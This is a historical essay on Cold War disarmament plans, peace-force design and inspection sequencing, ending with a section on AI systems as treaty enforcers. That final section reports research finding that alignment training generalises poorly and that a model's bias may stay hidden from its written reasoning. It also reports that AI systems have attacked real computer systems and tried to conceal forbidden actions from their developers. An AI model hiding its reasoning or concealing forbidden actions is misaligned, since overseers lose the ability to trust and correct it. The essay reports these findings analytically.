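Kennedy's adviser John McCloy and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, negotiated in Washington, Moscow and New York between June and September 1961. On 25 July Kennedy responded to Soviet pressure on West Berlin by announcing a military build-up. Two days later, according to a record of the conversation in *Problems of Disarmament* (1961), Khrushchev told McCloy that the speech amounted to an ultimatum. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August, and on 1 September the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing.

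McCloy and Zorin kept working. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961) shows McCloy offering a preamble that closely followed Soviet wording from July. On 20 September the two governments sent the UN the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961), which contained eight principles.

States would disband their forces, close their bases and military schools, and stop military spending. They would do this in stages with fixed time limits, and no stage could give any state a military advantage. Inspectors from a new International Disarmament Organization would have access to all necessary places "without veto". States would also provide "agreed manpower" for a UN peace force, which would have "agreed types of armaments" and be able to deter or suppress any illegal use of arms.

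The principles removed the veto over inspection but did not mention the veto over punishment, which Baruch had tried to remove in 1946. They also did not specify who would command the force. McCloy and Zorin could not agree on whether inspectors could check the weapons that states still held, so they addressed it in separate letters.

NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks* reported that diplomats saw the statement as a major breakthrough, although the two governments had not agreed on who should take part in the next talks. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was more cautious. In a telephone call quoted in a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, he told the White House that the statement was "not a disarmament agreement or plan".

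### The Soviet draft and the American outline

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on a committee of eighteen nations, five from each bloc and eight from neither. It met in Geneva in March 1962 without France, which refused to take its seat. On 15 March the Soviet Union submitted its *Draft Treaty on General and Complete Disarmament under Strict International Control* (1962). The United States followed on 18 April with a treaty outline, which Stevenson (1962) later circulated at the UN in *Question of General and Complete Disarmament*.

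| | Soviet draft, March 1962 | American outline, April 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four years, including six months to set up the inspectorate | Two stages of three years, then a third of a length still to be agreed |
| American and Soviet forces | 1.7 million each after the first stage, 1 million after the second, then only police | 2.1 million each, then 1.05 million, then only forces for internal order |
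| Conventional weapons | States destroy the weapons of each unit they disband | Main types cut by 30 per cent, then by half of the remainder, then to the needs of internal order |
| Missiles and bombers | All destroyed in the first stage | Cut by 30 per cent, then by half of the remainder, then abolished |
| Nuclear weapons | All destroyed in the second stage | No new material for bombs in the first stage, smaller stocks in the second, none after the third |
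| Foreign bases | All closed in the first stage | Some closed in the second stage, the rest in the third |
| Make-up of the peace force | National army units, and later police units, on call for the Security Council | A UN Peace Force, with manpower from member states, created in the first year of the second stage |
| Command | In the final system, representatives of three blocs, who must all agree | Left for negotiation during the first stage |
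| Arms | In the final system, light firearms | "Agreed types", enough that no state could challenge the force |

The Soviet cuts in manpower were deeper than they appear from the figures, because the Soviet limits included civilian employees and the American ones did not. But the main disagreement was over the order of steps. Under the Soviet draft, the United States would have had 15 months to destroy its missiles and nuclear bombers and bring its troops home across the Atlantic. It would still have had nuclear warheads but no lawful means of delivering them, while up to 1.7 million Soviet personnel could have stayed within reach of West Germany by land.

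The percentage cuts in the American plan favoured the side that started with more weapons. Suppose one country has 200 missiles and the other 40. After the first stage they have 140 and 28, and after the second 70 and 14. The ratio is still five to one, and the weaker country may fear that its last 14 missiles would not survive a surprise attack.

Each government could say that the other's plan broke the principle of balance, but the Soviet government moved some way towards the American position. In July 1962 it proposed to cut conventional weapons by 30 per cent in the first stage and by 35 per cent of the original number in the second, leaving 35 per cent, as in the American formula. It also extended its timetable to five years and raised the first limit on forces to 1.9 million. In September Gromyko offered to let the two superpowers keep an agreed number of intercontinental and defensive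 missiles until the end of the second stage, and in 1965 the Soviet delegation extended this to the end of the third. The offer addressed part of the American fear of losing all deterrence, but it did not specify how many missiles each side could keep.

### A force that no state could challenge

Under the American outline, governments would spend the three years of the first stage working out an agreement on the UN Peace Force's mission, size, location, command, training, supplies, funding and weapons. The Military Staff Committee had failed to agree on largely the same list after two and a half years, and the new force had to be far stronger than the one the committee had discussed.

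At the end of the second stage, the United States and the Soviet Union would each still have had over a million soldiers, about a third of their original weapons and some nuclear bombs. The Peace Force would then have grown as both countries gave these up. If it had outgrown the national forces early, governments would have had to arm a body that could defeat them before they knew how it would behave. If it had grown late, a state that had secretly kept part of its army could temporarily have been the strongest power in the world.

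The outline left open whether states would lend units or the UN would recruit individuals, as Clark and Sohn had proposed in 1958. It let states keep whatever organisation they needed to supply manpower, which suggests some continuing national role. It also let them keep developing and making weapons for the Peace Force after all other military production had stopped. The countries with those factories could have rearmed sooner than others or cut off the force's supplies in a dispute.

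The outline also did not settle who would order the Peace Force into action. It worked within the UN Charter, and if that meant an ordinary Security Council vote, the force could not lawfully have acted against the United States or the Soviet Union without that country's consent, even though it would have been strong enough to defeat either.

Bloomfield thought that the American plan amounted to a limited world government under another name. In *International Force in a Disarming—but Revolutionary—World* he added that planners had concentrated on a deliberate violation by a superpower and might have little to offer against smaller conflicts and unclear enemies. The UN force in the Congo was facing such problems while the delegates met in Geneva. Heavy bombers would have helped it little, and a force with both bombers and enough infantry for such operations would have cost more and frightened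 more governments.

### Police with light firearms

The Soviet plan called for one force before disarmament and a different one after it. Between the treaty's signing and its entry into force, all members would have concluded their Article 43 agreements and kept the promised units within their own borders, as the Soviet delegation had wanted in 1947. The draft allowed six months for ratification, so governments would have had to quickly reach the agreements that the great powers had given up on in 1948.

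After the third stage, states would have had only police, which the draft also called militia, and each would have kept some ready to serve the Security Council. Commanders from the three blocs would have had to agree on every question, as in Khrushchev's plan for the Secretary-General's office, so any one of them could have blocked an operation the Council had approved.

The draft left blank the number of police each country could keep. That number mattered because, in a world with only light firearms, the country with the most police would have had the strongest army. Other countries' police could hardly have marched into the Soviet Union, China or the United States to search for hidden tanks. They could have dealt with a small country that had not rearmed.

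This weakness was also the plan's main attraction for the Soviet government after its experience in the Congo, because an international force armed with rifles and led by three commanders posed little danger to it.

### Nuclear weapons for the peace force

The McCloy–Zorin principles limited states to "non-nuclear" arms but did not use that word for the peace force, which left open whether the force could have nuclear weapons. The American outline also left this open. The Soviet draft ruled out a nuclear-armed force, since it would have abolished all nuclear weapons and given the final force only light firearms.

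Clark and Sohn had wanted the peace force to have a nuclear reserve to deter governments that hid bombs. A government with ten hidden bombs could destroy the ports and airfields that a conventional force needed, or threaten the capitals of the countries supplying the force's soldiers. A force with nuclear weapons could threaten retaliation. But a command that needed the agreement of three blocs might never use them, while a single commander who could use them without delay would have more power than any national leader. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union solved this problem.

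### Schelling on the race to rearm

Thomas Schelling, an American economist known for his work on deterrence, examined the military side of the problem in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963). He doubted that anyone would find an ideal strategy for an international force facing industrial countries that once had nuclear weapons, since the existing nuclear powers could hardly find one for themselves. He noted that political sensitivity kept even NATO from planning for certain contingencies. A peace force would have had more trouble planning, because its most dangerous possible opponents would also have been its most important members. American and Soviet officers on its staff would have had to prepare secret plans for war against their own countries.

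Schelling also left open how a distrustful political body might control its generals. He recalled that Rome had let two generals command on alternate days during Hannibal's invasion. The Romans lost the battle of Cannae under that arrangement. The Soviet plan would have required three commanders to agree.

In 1962 Schelling published an article on deterrence in a disarmed world, and he returned to the subject when abolishing nuclear weapons became a popular aim again. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), he argued that what matters is how many weapons a country could build and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but a country that had made them before might need only a few weeks. It could also cheat easily, because enough plutonium for a bomb would, Schelling reckoned, fit in his freezer.

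Suppose two disarmed countries quarrel. One could build its first bomb in six weeks and the other in eight, and each could then build one a week. If they start at the same time, the first country is the only one with bombs for two weeks. It can use them on the other's laboratories and plants, or demand that the other admit inspectors and stop. The slower country therefore has a strong reason to start early, and the faster one has a reason to start as soon as it suspects this, even if neither wants a war. Schelling concluded that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". He allowed that former nuclear powers might deter one another by promising to match any rearmament, or might agree to rebuild small arsenals together under inspection.

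Schelling's 2009 essay did not consider what a strong international force might change. In a reply for the Arms Control Center that December, Bollfrass argued that the great powers would disarm only after setting up a system for a swift conventional response to violations. Governments would then have less to gain from rebuilding weapons and less to fear from a rival who tried. In the example above, a peace force that reliably arrived within six weeks would remove most of the incentive to race. But Bollfrass assumed the force would be reliable, and negotiators had never managed to design one that was. If governments doubted that the force would come in time, they would have to prepare as Schelling described, and their preparations would make the others more nervous.

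### Occupying territory or threatening cities

To stop a large state from rearming, a peace force could invade and occupy it. Occupation would let inspectors search everywhere and give the best assurance that the government did not resume rearming, but it would be very slow. In 1990 the American-led coalition needed more than five months to assemble its troops against Iraq, which had fewer than 20 million people. Germany sent about three million soldiers into the Soviet Union in 1941 and did not conquer it. Even Clark and Sohn's largest standing force of 600,000 would have been far too small to occupy the Soviet Union or the United States against serious resistance.

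Threatening to destroy cities would be much faster and would need fewer soldiers. But the threat would be against people who had not decided to rearm and might not know about it. The authority would have to convince a government that it would kill hundreds of thousands of civilians because inspectors had been turned away from a factory. If the government already had a few bombs, it could threaten cities in return. The authority would then face the same risks as a nuclear-armed state in 1962, but would have to make its decisions by committee.

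Bombing the weapons plants would do less harm to civilians, and the inspectors' records would help locate the targets. Bombing could delay a rearming state for some time, but it could not reach plutonium hidden in an unknown place. The force might then still have to choose between invasion and threats.

The United States promised a force that "no state could challenge" without distinguishing between defeating a disarmed country's police, governing that country, and making its leaders hand over a hidden bomb. A force could win every battle against the police and still be unable to do either of the others.

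### The Geneva talks

The delegates in Geneva began with the general parts of a treaty and the first stage. The Americans and Soviets produced some joint texts, including a *Working draft of Article 4 of Part II of the treaty*, which corresponds to the list of first-stage tasks in the Soviet draft. According to the United Nations record, the Romanian delegate complained that the Americans still offered only an outline, although the principles of 1961 had already provided one. The complaint was fair, but many articles of the Soviet draft also left the difficult numbers blank.

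In November 1962, a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, several governments told a General Assembly committee that the talks had achieved nothing. According to the United Nations record, Arthur Dean replied for the United States that both sides had at least submitted drafts. The Americans kept amending their draft until August 1963 and the Soviets theirs until April 1965, but they never agreed on the first stage.

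The talks ended without a final vote or walkout, as the committee gradually turned to smaller measures. By 1967 its main business was the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That August, the American and Soviet delegations submitted identical drafts of the treaty, which they had never done for general disarmament.

### Whether the governments meant it

The two governments' military decisions are strong evidence that neither expected to disarm soon. On 30 October 1961, less than six weeks after the joint statement, the Soviet Union tested the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed testing in the atmosphere on 25 April 1962, a week after presenting its outline. In May Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

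A government can arm while it waits for a treaty, so these actions do not prove that the proposals were mere propaganda. The first stages are a better test of intent because they would have taken effect soon. Each government could expect the other to reject its terms. The Soviet draft required the United States to give up, almost at once, the weapons and bases its allies depended on. The American outline required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while it was still the weaker nuclear power, and left the abolition of nuclear weapons to a later stage with no date.

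The American outline had further conditions that would have been very hard to meet. The second stage could not begin until every militarily significant state had joined, including communist China, which Washington did not recognise. If any permanent member of the proposed control council disputed that the conditions were met, the Security Council would decide. The outline also required all parties to accept the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction without reservation. The United States had its own reservation, which Senator Connally had introduced in 1946 and the Senate had shown no wish to drop.

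Bloomfield suspected that American officials had proposed the peace force "without full comprehension of its implications". His explanation is more convincing than the idea that they had planned a trap. Western governments needed a response to Khrushchev's popular proposal, and with a peace force they could say who would protect a disarmed country. They could put off the details because the force would come only after several years and two difficult agreements.

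Khrushchev probably did want to spend less on soldiers. In January 1960 he had announced a cut of 1.2 million in the Soviet armed forces, and he suspended it only during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The changes his government made in 1962 also answered real Western objections, which suggests it wanted more than a slogan. But he did not offer to put the Soviet Union under a force that could defeat it, and the West would not have given up its weapons without such a force. Most likely, both governments wanted some limits on the arms race and hoped to look better than the other to neutral countries, but neither seriously prepared to live without an army.

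### The partial agreements

Several measures that both governments had included in their plans later became separate agreements.

| Measure in both plans | Later agreement |
|---|---|
| Fast communication between heads of government | The Washington–Moscow hotline, June 1963 |
| An end to nuclear tests | The partial test ban of August 1963, which still allowed underground tests |
| No weapons of mass destruction in orbit | The Outer Space Treaty, 1967 |
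| No spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Abolition of biological and chemical weapons | The conventions of 1972 and 1993 |

The missile crisis had made the need for a hotline obvious. Other governments had also been pressing for a test ban. In November 1962 the General Assembly urged the nuclear powers to stop at least their tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The State Department's *Editorial Note* gives the vote as 75 to none, with 21 abstentions.

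None of these agreements created an international force or required a great power to give up its army or its nuclear weapons. To make the Non-Proliferation Treaty more acceptable to countries without nuclear weapons, its parties made a promise, still in force, to negotiate on nuclear disarmament and on "general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control". The General Assembly declared the 1970s a Disarmament Decade, but a United Nations text from the end of the decade reported no real progress towards a treaty on general and complete disarmament.

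## Whether to inspect first or disarm first

The American and Soviet drafts of 1962 put the steps of disarmament in different orders, which the two governments had been arguing about since 1946. The United States wanted inspectors at work before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it opened its territory. Either order required one government to take its greatest risk first and trust the other to follow.

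### American plans for a gradual transfer

In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, suggested that the United States make the opening offer: it would stop all work on atomic weapons if the Soviet Union did the same. "The only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him," he wrote in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*. The cabinet was unenthusiastic about the proposal.

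Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, preferred to build trust in steps. The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* describes the three stages he proposed that November. Countries would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. They would then exchange practical knowledge and set up an inspection system. They would not agree to use atomic energy solely for peaceful purposes until the third stage.

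Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively suggested that the country keep making bomb material but store it in bars, and later invite inspectors to check them. The United States could still have made bombs from the bars after some preparation, so it would have given up little. The step would also have given Moscow some reassurance about a sudden attack, though Bush and Groves did not offer to dismantle existing bombs. Baruch's plan included no such early step.

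The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants thought the authority had to begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium and bringing them under control, because every other step depended on this. They thought governments could negotiate when the United States would hand over its plants and bombs. According to Wu, the consultants had not wanted to write about stages at all, because that implied distrust of Moscow, but Acheson's committee insisted. Bush argued that the American army was demobilizing and the Soviet army was not, so a transfer in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. Groves wanted to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

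The consultants answered, in the text on Atomic Archive, that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point, because its plants would still be on American soil. This reassured Americans, but Soviet readers could conclude that their own position would be unfavourable.

Baruch also made gathering information about uranium and thorium one of the authority's first tasks, and he set no date for disposing of the bombs. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) record a private discussion of this among his staff and senior officers that August. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, whatever the public believed. General Ridgway thought it should dispose of them only after every nation had proved its good faith through every stage. Groves estimated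 that the stages would take at least five years even if they overlapped. General Kenney suggested that the Military Staff Committee certify each stage. This would have preserved a veto over the timetable, even though Baruch was asking other countries to give up the veto over punishment.

### Gromyko's three months and Wallace's two cards

Gromyko's plan of June 1946 reversed the order by putting disarmament first. According to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand, the draft convention would have required countries to destroy their atomic weapons within three months. An agreement on control would follow, but Wu notes that the Soviet side itself recognised that this could not be guaranteed.

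Henry Wallace made the best-known case against the American plan to inspect first and disarm later in his letter to Truman of 23 July. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, because the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The Americans had a stock of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world, yet they were asking Moscow to show both cards at the start and would then decide whether to continue the game. Wallace wanted a treaty that committed the United States to destroy its bombs on a set date or after specified actions by others. *Wallace Again*, a press report, adds that he favoured seeking an agreement even if Moscow might prefer to stall until it had caught up.

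Wallace was unfair to Baruch on one point. Baruch's delegation had proposed that the treaty itself set the order of the stages and the date for outlawing bombs, so the United States could not have decided them alone once the treaty was in force. But the Americans never suggested a date, and their private discussion in August supports Wallace's suspicion that they wanted to keep the decision open.

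The table combines the Acheson–Lilienthal transition with Baruch's position on the bombs, and compares it with the Soviet order.

| Stage | The United States has given up | The Soviet Union has given up | The United States keeps if Moscow walks out | The Soviet Union keeps if Washington walks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American order: talks | Some theoretical secrets | Nothing | Bombs, plants and know-how | Its secrets and its larger army |
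| American order: uranium survey and control | Control of its ore | Control of its ore, and secrecy about it | Bombs, plants, know-how and a map of Soviet ore | Its army, and the mines on its soil |
| American order: the authority takes over plants and builds more abroad | Legal control of its plants, and most technical secrets | The right to a national programme | Bombs, and the plants on its soil | Its army, and any new plants on its soil |
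| American order: disposal of bombs | Its bombs | Nothing more | The plants on its soil | Its army, and the plants on its soil |
| Soviet order: ban and destruction | Its bombs | The right to make bombs | Bomb material, plants and know-how | Its army, its secrets and any hidden programme |
| Soviet order: inspection of declared plants | Secrecy about those plants | Secrecy about those plants | Bomb material, plants and know-how | Its army and any hidden programme |

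Wallace's argument is strongest on how easily each side could reverse its losses. The United States could rebuild a bomb it had taken apart, but the Soviet government could not make Americans forget where its mines were. Gromyko's proposal to disarm first was also less dangerous to the United States at first than officials implied. The country had nine bombs in 1946, and the Soviet delegation accepted that the nuclear material inside them need not be destroyed. American engineers could have made new bombs from it long before the Soviet Union had its first. The danger would have grown over the following years if the United States had kept its public promise to disarm, because Soviet scientists would have continued their weapons work in secret.

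Delegates to the UNAEC could not even agree on what "destruction" meant. The majority eventually recommended that the UNAEC decide when each stage was complete. The Soviet Union had no veto there and usually lost the votes, so it would have had to open its territory and then rely on its opponents to declare that it was time for the United States to disarm.

### Soviet proposals from 1947 to 1955

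The Soviet inspection proposals of June 1947 still put the ban on atomic weapons first. On 25 September 1948 the Soviet government proposed to ban atomic weapons and cut the forces of the Security Council's permanent members by a third (reprinted in Potyarkin and Kortunov 1986, *The USSR Proposes Disarmament*). That autumn it also offered to bring the ban and an agreement on control into force at the same time.

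A ban can take effect in a day, but an inspectorate needs years to recruit staff and learn where to look. Western governments therefore replied that the United States would still be disarming first under this exchange. In 1951 and 1952 they proposed that countries disclose their forces in stages, leaving the most sensitive atomic information until last. This would have required the Soviet Union to describe its army while American atomic secrets stayed safe, and it refused.

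On 10 May 1955 the Soviet government moved a long way towards the Western position. It accepted Western ceilings on the size of armies and agreed that the destruction of nuclear weapons could wait until countries had made three-quarters of their conventional cuts. It also admitted that a government could make nuclear weapons without any inspectors finding out and stockpile them for a surprise attack.

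By 1955 the difficulty of verifying how much bomb material a country had already made was a serious problem for any plan to abolish the bomb. If a country had made enough for 1,000 bombs and inspectors could reconstruct its past output only to within 5 per cent, it could hide enough for 50 bombs within the margin of error. Large forces moving before an attack would be easier to detect than hidden material, so the Soviet proposal relied at first on inspectors watching for them at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields.

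The admission did not bring the two sides closer to agreement. American officials concluded that if nobody could find hidden bombs, giving up their own was too dangerous, whether inspection came before or after disarmament. At the Geneva summit in July, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military sites and photograph each other's territory from the air. His proposal offered inspection without disarmament, and Khrushchev called it espionage. In September Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, placed a reservation on all earlier American positions. The following summer, American U-2 aircraft began photographing the Soviet Union without its permission.

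### The weapons that states kept

The dispute returned in 1961, in the letters that McCloy and Zorin exchanged on 20 September, the day they announced their agreed principles. McCloy wanted inspectors to confirm at every stage that the forces a country still had were within the agreed limit. Zorin accepted inspection of the weapons a country destroyed but said that checking what it kept would amount to legalised espionage.

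If a country declares 300 missiles and destroys 100 in front of inspectors, the inspectors know that 100 are gone but not whether 200 or 400 are left. McCloy's demand was reasonable because without it a country could appear to disarm by destroying old weapons while hiding new ones. But inspectors who count the remaining missiles also learn where they are.

In the same month, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles to between 10 and 25, far fewer than Washington had feared. Inspectors counting them on the ground would have confirmed how weak the Soviet force was and given the Americans an accurate list of targets while the United States still had most of its own weapons. Zorin's objection therefore made military sense even if his government did not intend to cheat.

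### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modeled this problem formally. One state might secretly arm, while a second watches it and can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or an attack. The first state can stay closed, leaving the second to rely on spies and satellites, or it can admit inspectors. Inspectors are more likely to catch cheating, but what they see may also help the second state win a war.

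An agreement must meet what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency and security requirements. Transparency requires inspection good enough that the first state expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Security requires that inspection reveal so little else that the second state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. In each round, the chance that cheating comes to light is λ + τ(1 − λ), where λ is the chance that the secret programme succeeds and τ is the chance of detecting one that has not yet succeeded. A successful programme comes to light because the state reveals its new weapon to gain bargaining power. More inspection raises τ, but it may also make an attack more attractive.

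A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the conditions can conflict. The first state gains 60 points if it cheats unnoticed and loses 40 if it is caught. If the second state knows nothing, an attack is worth 40 points less to it than the agreement. Each 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of detection makes an attack 5 points more attractive if few other secrets are near the inspected sites, and 10 points more attractive if many are.

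| Chance of catching a cheat | First state's expected gain from cheating | Second state's gain from attacking, few secrets nearby | Second state's gain from attacking, many secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | −30 | −20 |
| 40% | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| 80% | −20 | 0 | 40 |

The first state has no reason to cheat once the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent. If there are few secrets nearby, the second state gains from attacking only once that chance passes 80 per cent, so any inspections with a 60 to 80 per cent chance of detecting cheating will support an agreement. If there are many secrets nearby, the second state gains from attacking once the chance passes 40 per cent, so no level of inspection satisfies both governments.

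The model helps explain why neither order worked, although it doesn't include a sequence of disarmament steps. Under the American order, inspectors would have learned the most about Soviet territory while the United States was still armed and able to use the information. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have disarmed when it had little chance of detecting cheating.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection revealed only cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however quickly a state could arm, because the state could safely accept as much inspection as its rival wanted. This assumes that enough access makes detection almost certain. That may be true of a factory or an army, but the Soviet proposal of 1955 concerned material that a government might already have made and hidden. Their model deals with new efforts to arm, so it explains disputes over inspecting plants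 and bases better than it explains the difficulty of abolishing existing bombs.

The historical evidence supports the main point. In the early 1930s, British ministers opposed inspection partly because it would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and might lead France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A 1951 CIA report observed that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room to hide weapons but put more American secrets at risk. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office responsible for concealing banned weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. Iraq obstructed them even after suspending its weapons programmes, and American officials took this as a sign that it had something to hide.

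Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the problem arose in important cases, but not how many agreements would have succeeded without it. Stalin, for instance, wanted a bomb regardless of what inspectors might see.

### Smaller steps and simultaneous steps

Negotiators often tried to reduce the risk by dividing disarmament into smaller steps. If each side gives up 5 per cent of its missiles at a time, a partner that walks out gains little. This works best early on, when both sides still have plenty of weapons. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less to a country that has 100 of its own. As the numbers fall, each hidden bomb becomes more valuable and inspections have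 to become more intrusive, so smaller steps postpone the hardest stage without making it easier.

Plans to disarm in stages do little to protect secrets. A government can destroy its missiles a few at a time, but one inspection may reveal the location of a whole base.

Simultaneous steps solve the problem of who goes first only if both sides can complete their steps in about the same time and check that the other has done so. Two countries can each burn ten bombers on the same morning, but the Soviet offer of 1948 showed that they cannot easily exchange a stock of bombs for an inspectorate. The bars of bomb material that Bush and Groves suggested in 1945 might have made a better exchange. The United States could have stored its new material under seal while the Soviet Union admitted the first geologists. Either government could have reversed most of its step, although the Soviet Union could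 not have taken back what the geologists had learned.

### Louis Sohn's random zones

Louis Sohn, who had drafted a world disarmament plan with Grenville Clark, proposed a way to open a country to inspection gradually. Its government would declare its total weapons, divide its territory into zones and state how many weapons were in each. Inspectors would then enter some zones chosen at random, and these would stay open to them. The share of territory open to inspection would grow with the share of weapons destroyed. The American treaty outline of 1962 offered this method as one possibility, but the Soviet government did not accept it.

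Suppose a country has 20 zones and has cut its weapons by 30 per cent, so inspectors open six. If it has hidden weapons in four zones, the inspectors have a 79 per cent chance of opening at least one of those zones. In the invented example above, that would be enough to deter cheating. The other 14 zones stay closed, so a rival learns much less than it would from inspecting the whole country.

But if the government hides everything in one zone, the chance of opening that zone falls to 30 per cent. This makes Sohn's method much better at finding a secret army, which needs space, than at finding a few bombs. Both figures assume that inspectors find whatever is in an open zone and that the government cannot move weapons out before they arrive. To prevent that, inspectors would have to guard the zone boundaries as soon as the draw was made.

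Random choice would not have protected a country whose most important weapons were in only a few places. In 1961, one unlucky draw could have exposed a large part of the Soviet intercontinental missile force.

### Agreements that avoided the problem

Coe and Vaynman find that most successful agreements limited weapons that each side could count from outside. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites that could photograph silos, so neither government had to open its territory first.

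The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did need inspectors, because the missiles were mobile. The United States had at first demanded access to any site at any time, but it realised that it could not accept such inspections itself, and the negotiators settled for narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military's secrecy mostly concealed waste and incompetence. New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) suggests a wider pattern in which leadership changes and other domestic political upheavals can make arms control possible.

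The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. They also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither risked defeat if the other had hidden a few missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

South Africa disarmed first and was inspected afterwards, which is close to the sequence Gromyko proposed. It built six atomic bombs, dismantled them in secret and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme only in March 1993. IAEA inspectors then compared the production records with the remaining material and found no sign that anything was missing.

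South Africa's government had decided to disarm by itself, so it did not need a rival to match each step. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. No enemy was waiting to use the inspectors' findings to plan an attack. Inspectors could also verify disarmament from the programme's records, because the country had made only six bombs and a 5 per cent error in the accounts would amount to less than one bomb.

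## Which obstacles a machine enforcer would remove

South Africa could open its records because it had no rival that would exploit them. Governments with rivals have usually distrusted inspectors because of whom they worked for and what else they would see. An AI system might remove both objections, and some writers want AI to punish violations as well as find them. No government has yet accepted an AI system as the judge or enforcer of an arms agreement, so any claim about what such a system would change is an inference from the older cases.

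### Inspecting, judging and punishing

A machine enforcer could have one of three levels of power. If it only inspects, it analyses satellite photographs, plant records and sensor readings and reports whether they are consistent with the agreement. Governments can act on the report or ignore it. If it also judges, the treaty makes its findings binding and no council can overturn them, but governments still have to carry out the response. If it also imposes the penalty, it controls something the violator would not want to lose, such as money on deposit, codes that keep computer chips running, or weapons.

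Even reporting that a state complies means applying a rule, so inspecting and judging differ mainly in the legal force of their findings. Punishing is a bigger step, because a machine can withhold money or codes by itself but would have to be given an army to occupy a country.

### Bias in officials and in models

An AI system has no salary or career at home, unlike the inspectors on loan to the UN's special commission in Iraq. Governments could also test its impartiality in a way that nobody could test Hammarskjöld's, by writing 10,000 imaginary cases, swapping the names of the two countries in each, and counting how often the verdict changed.

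Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make a broader case for trusting such systems. They consider artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Designers might make it pursue a goal more single-mindedly than people, who also want status and survival. Testers could put it through simulated emergencies and perhaps read its thoughts. But *AGI and Lock-in* argues only that this is feasible. It depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has solved it.

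Evidence from 2026 gives governments reason to be cautious about such tests. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from a team at the AI company Anthropic that studies how models work internally, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". It adds that efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar result for one model and one method. Training on documents about misbehaving AI made the model do worse on tests that resembled the documents, but later training in reasoning tended to erase the effect. In more realistic tests, the model scored much the same whether the documents described good or bad behaviour.

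A machine could therefore pass all 10,000 name-swapping tests and still favour one side in a real crisis that resembled none of them. Its written reasoning might not reveal this bias. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden.

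Judges of the International Court of Justice usually side with their own countries, and a machine with a small, measured bias might well do better. But governments have long experience with biased judges. They can count the judges' votes, and a biased judge can be outvoted by colleagues. Governments have no comparable experience with a model whose faults might appear only in an emergency. Instead of doubting an official's sympathies, they would probably doubt how developers trained the model.

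Khrushchev's complaint that vague instructions force an official into political choices would also apply to a machine enforcer. A machine would have few such choices to make if its job were to compare seismic readings with written criteria, but with Hammarskjöld's mandate in the Congo it would have had to pick a side, as he did.

### Keeping what the inspector sees secret

Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspection revealed only cheating, states could always reach an agreement. A machine could come closer to this than any human inspector. It could examine everything at a site and report only whether the state was cheating. Its operators could then erase the rest of what it recorded, which they could not do with a human inspector's memory.

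The closest real plans to a machine enforcer concern AI itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put simple verification devices in the data centres and connect them to a facility that both sides had checked. Both governments would learn from the facility whether the rules were being followed, without seeing the underlying data.

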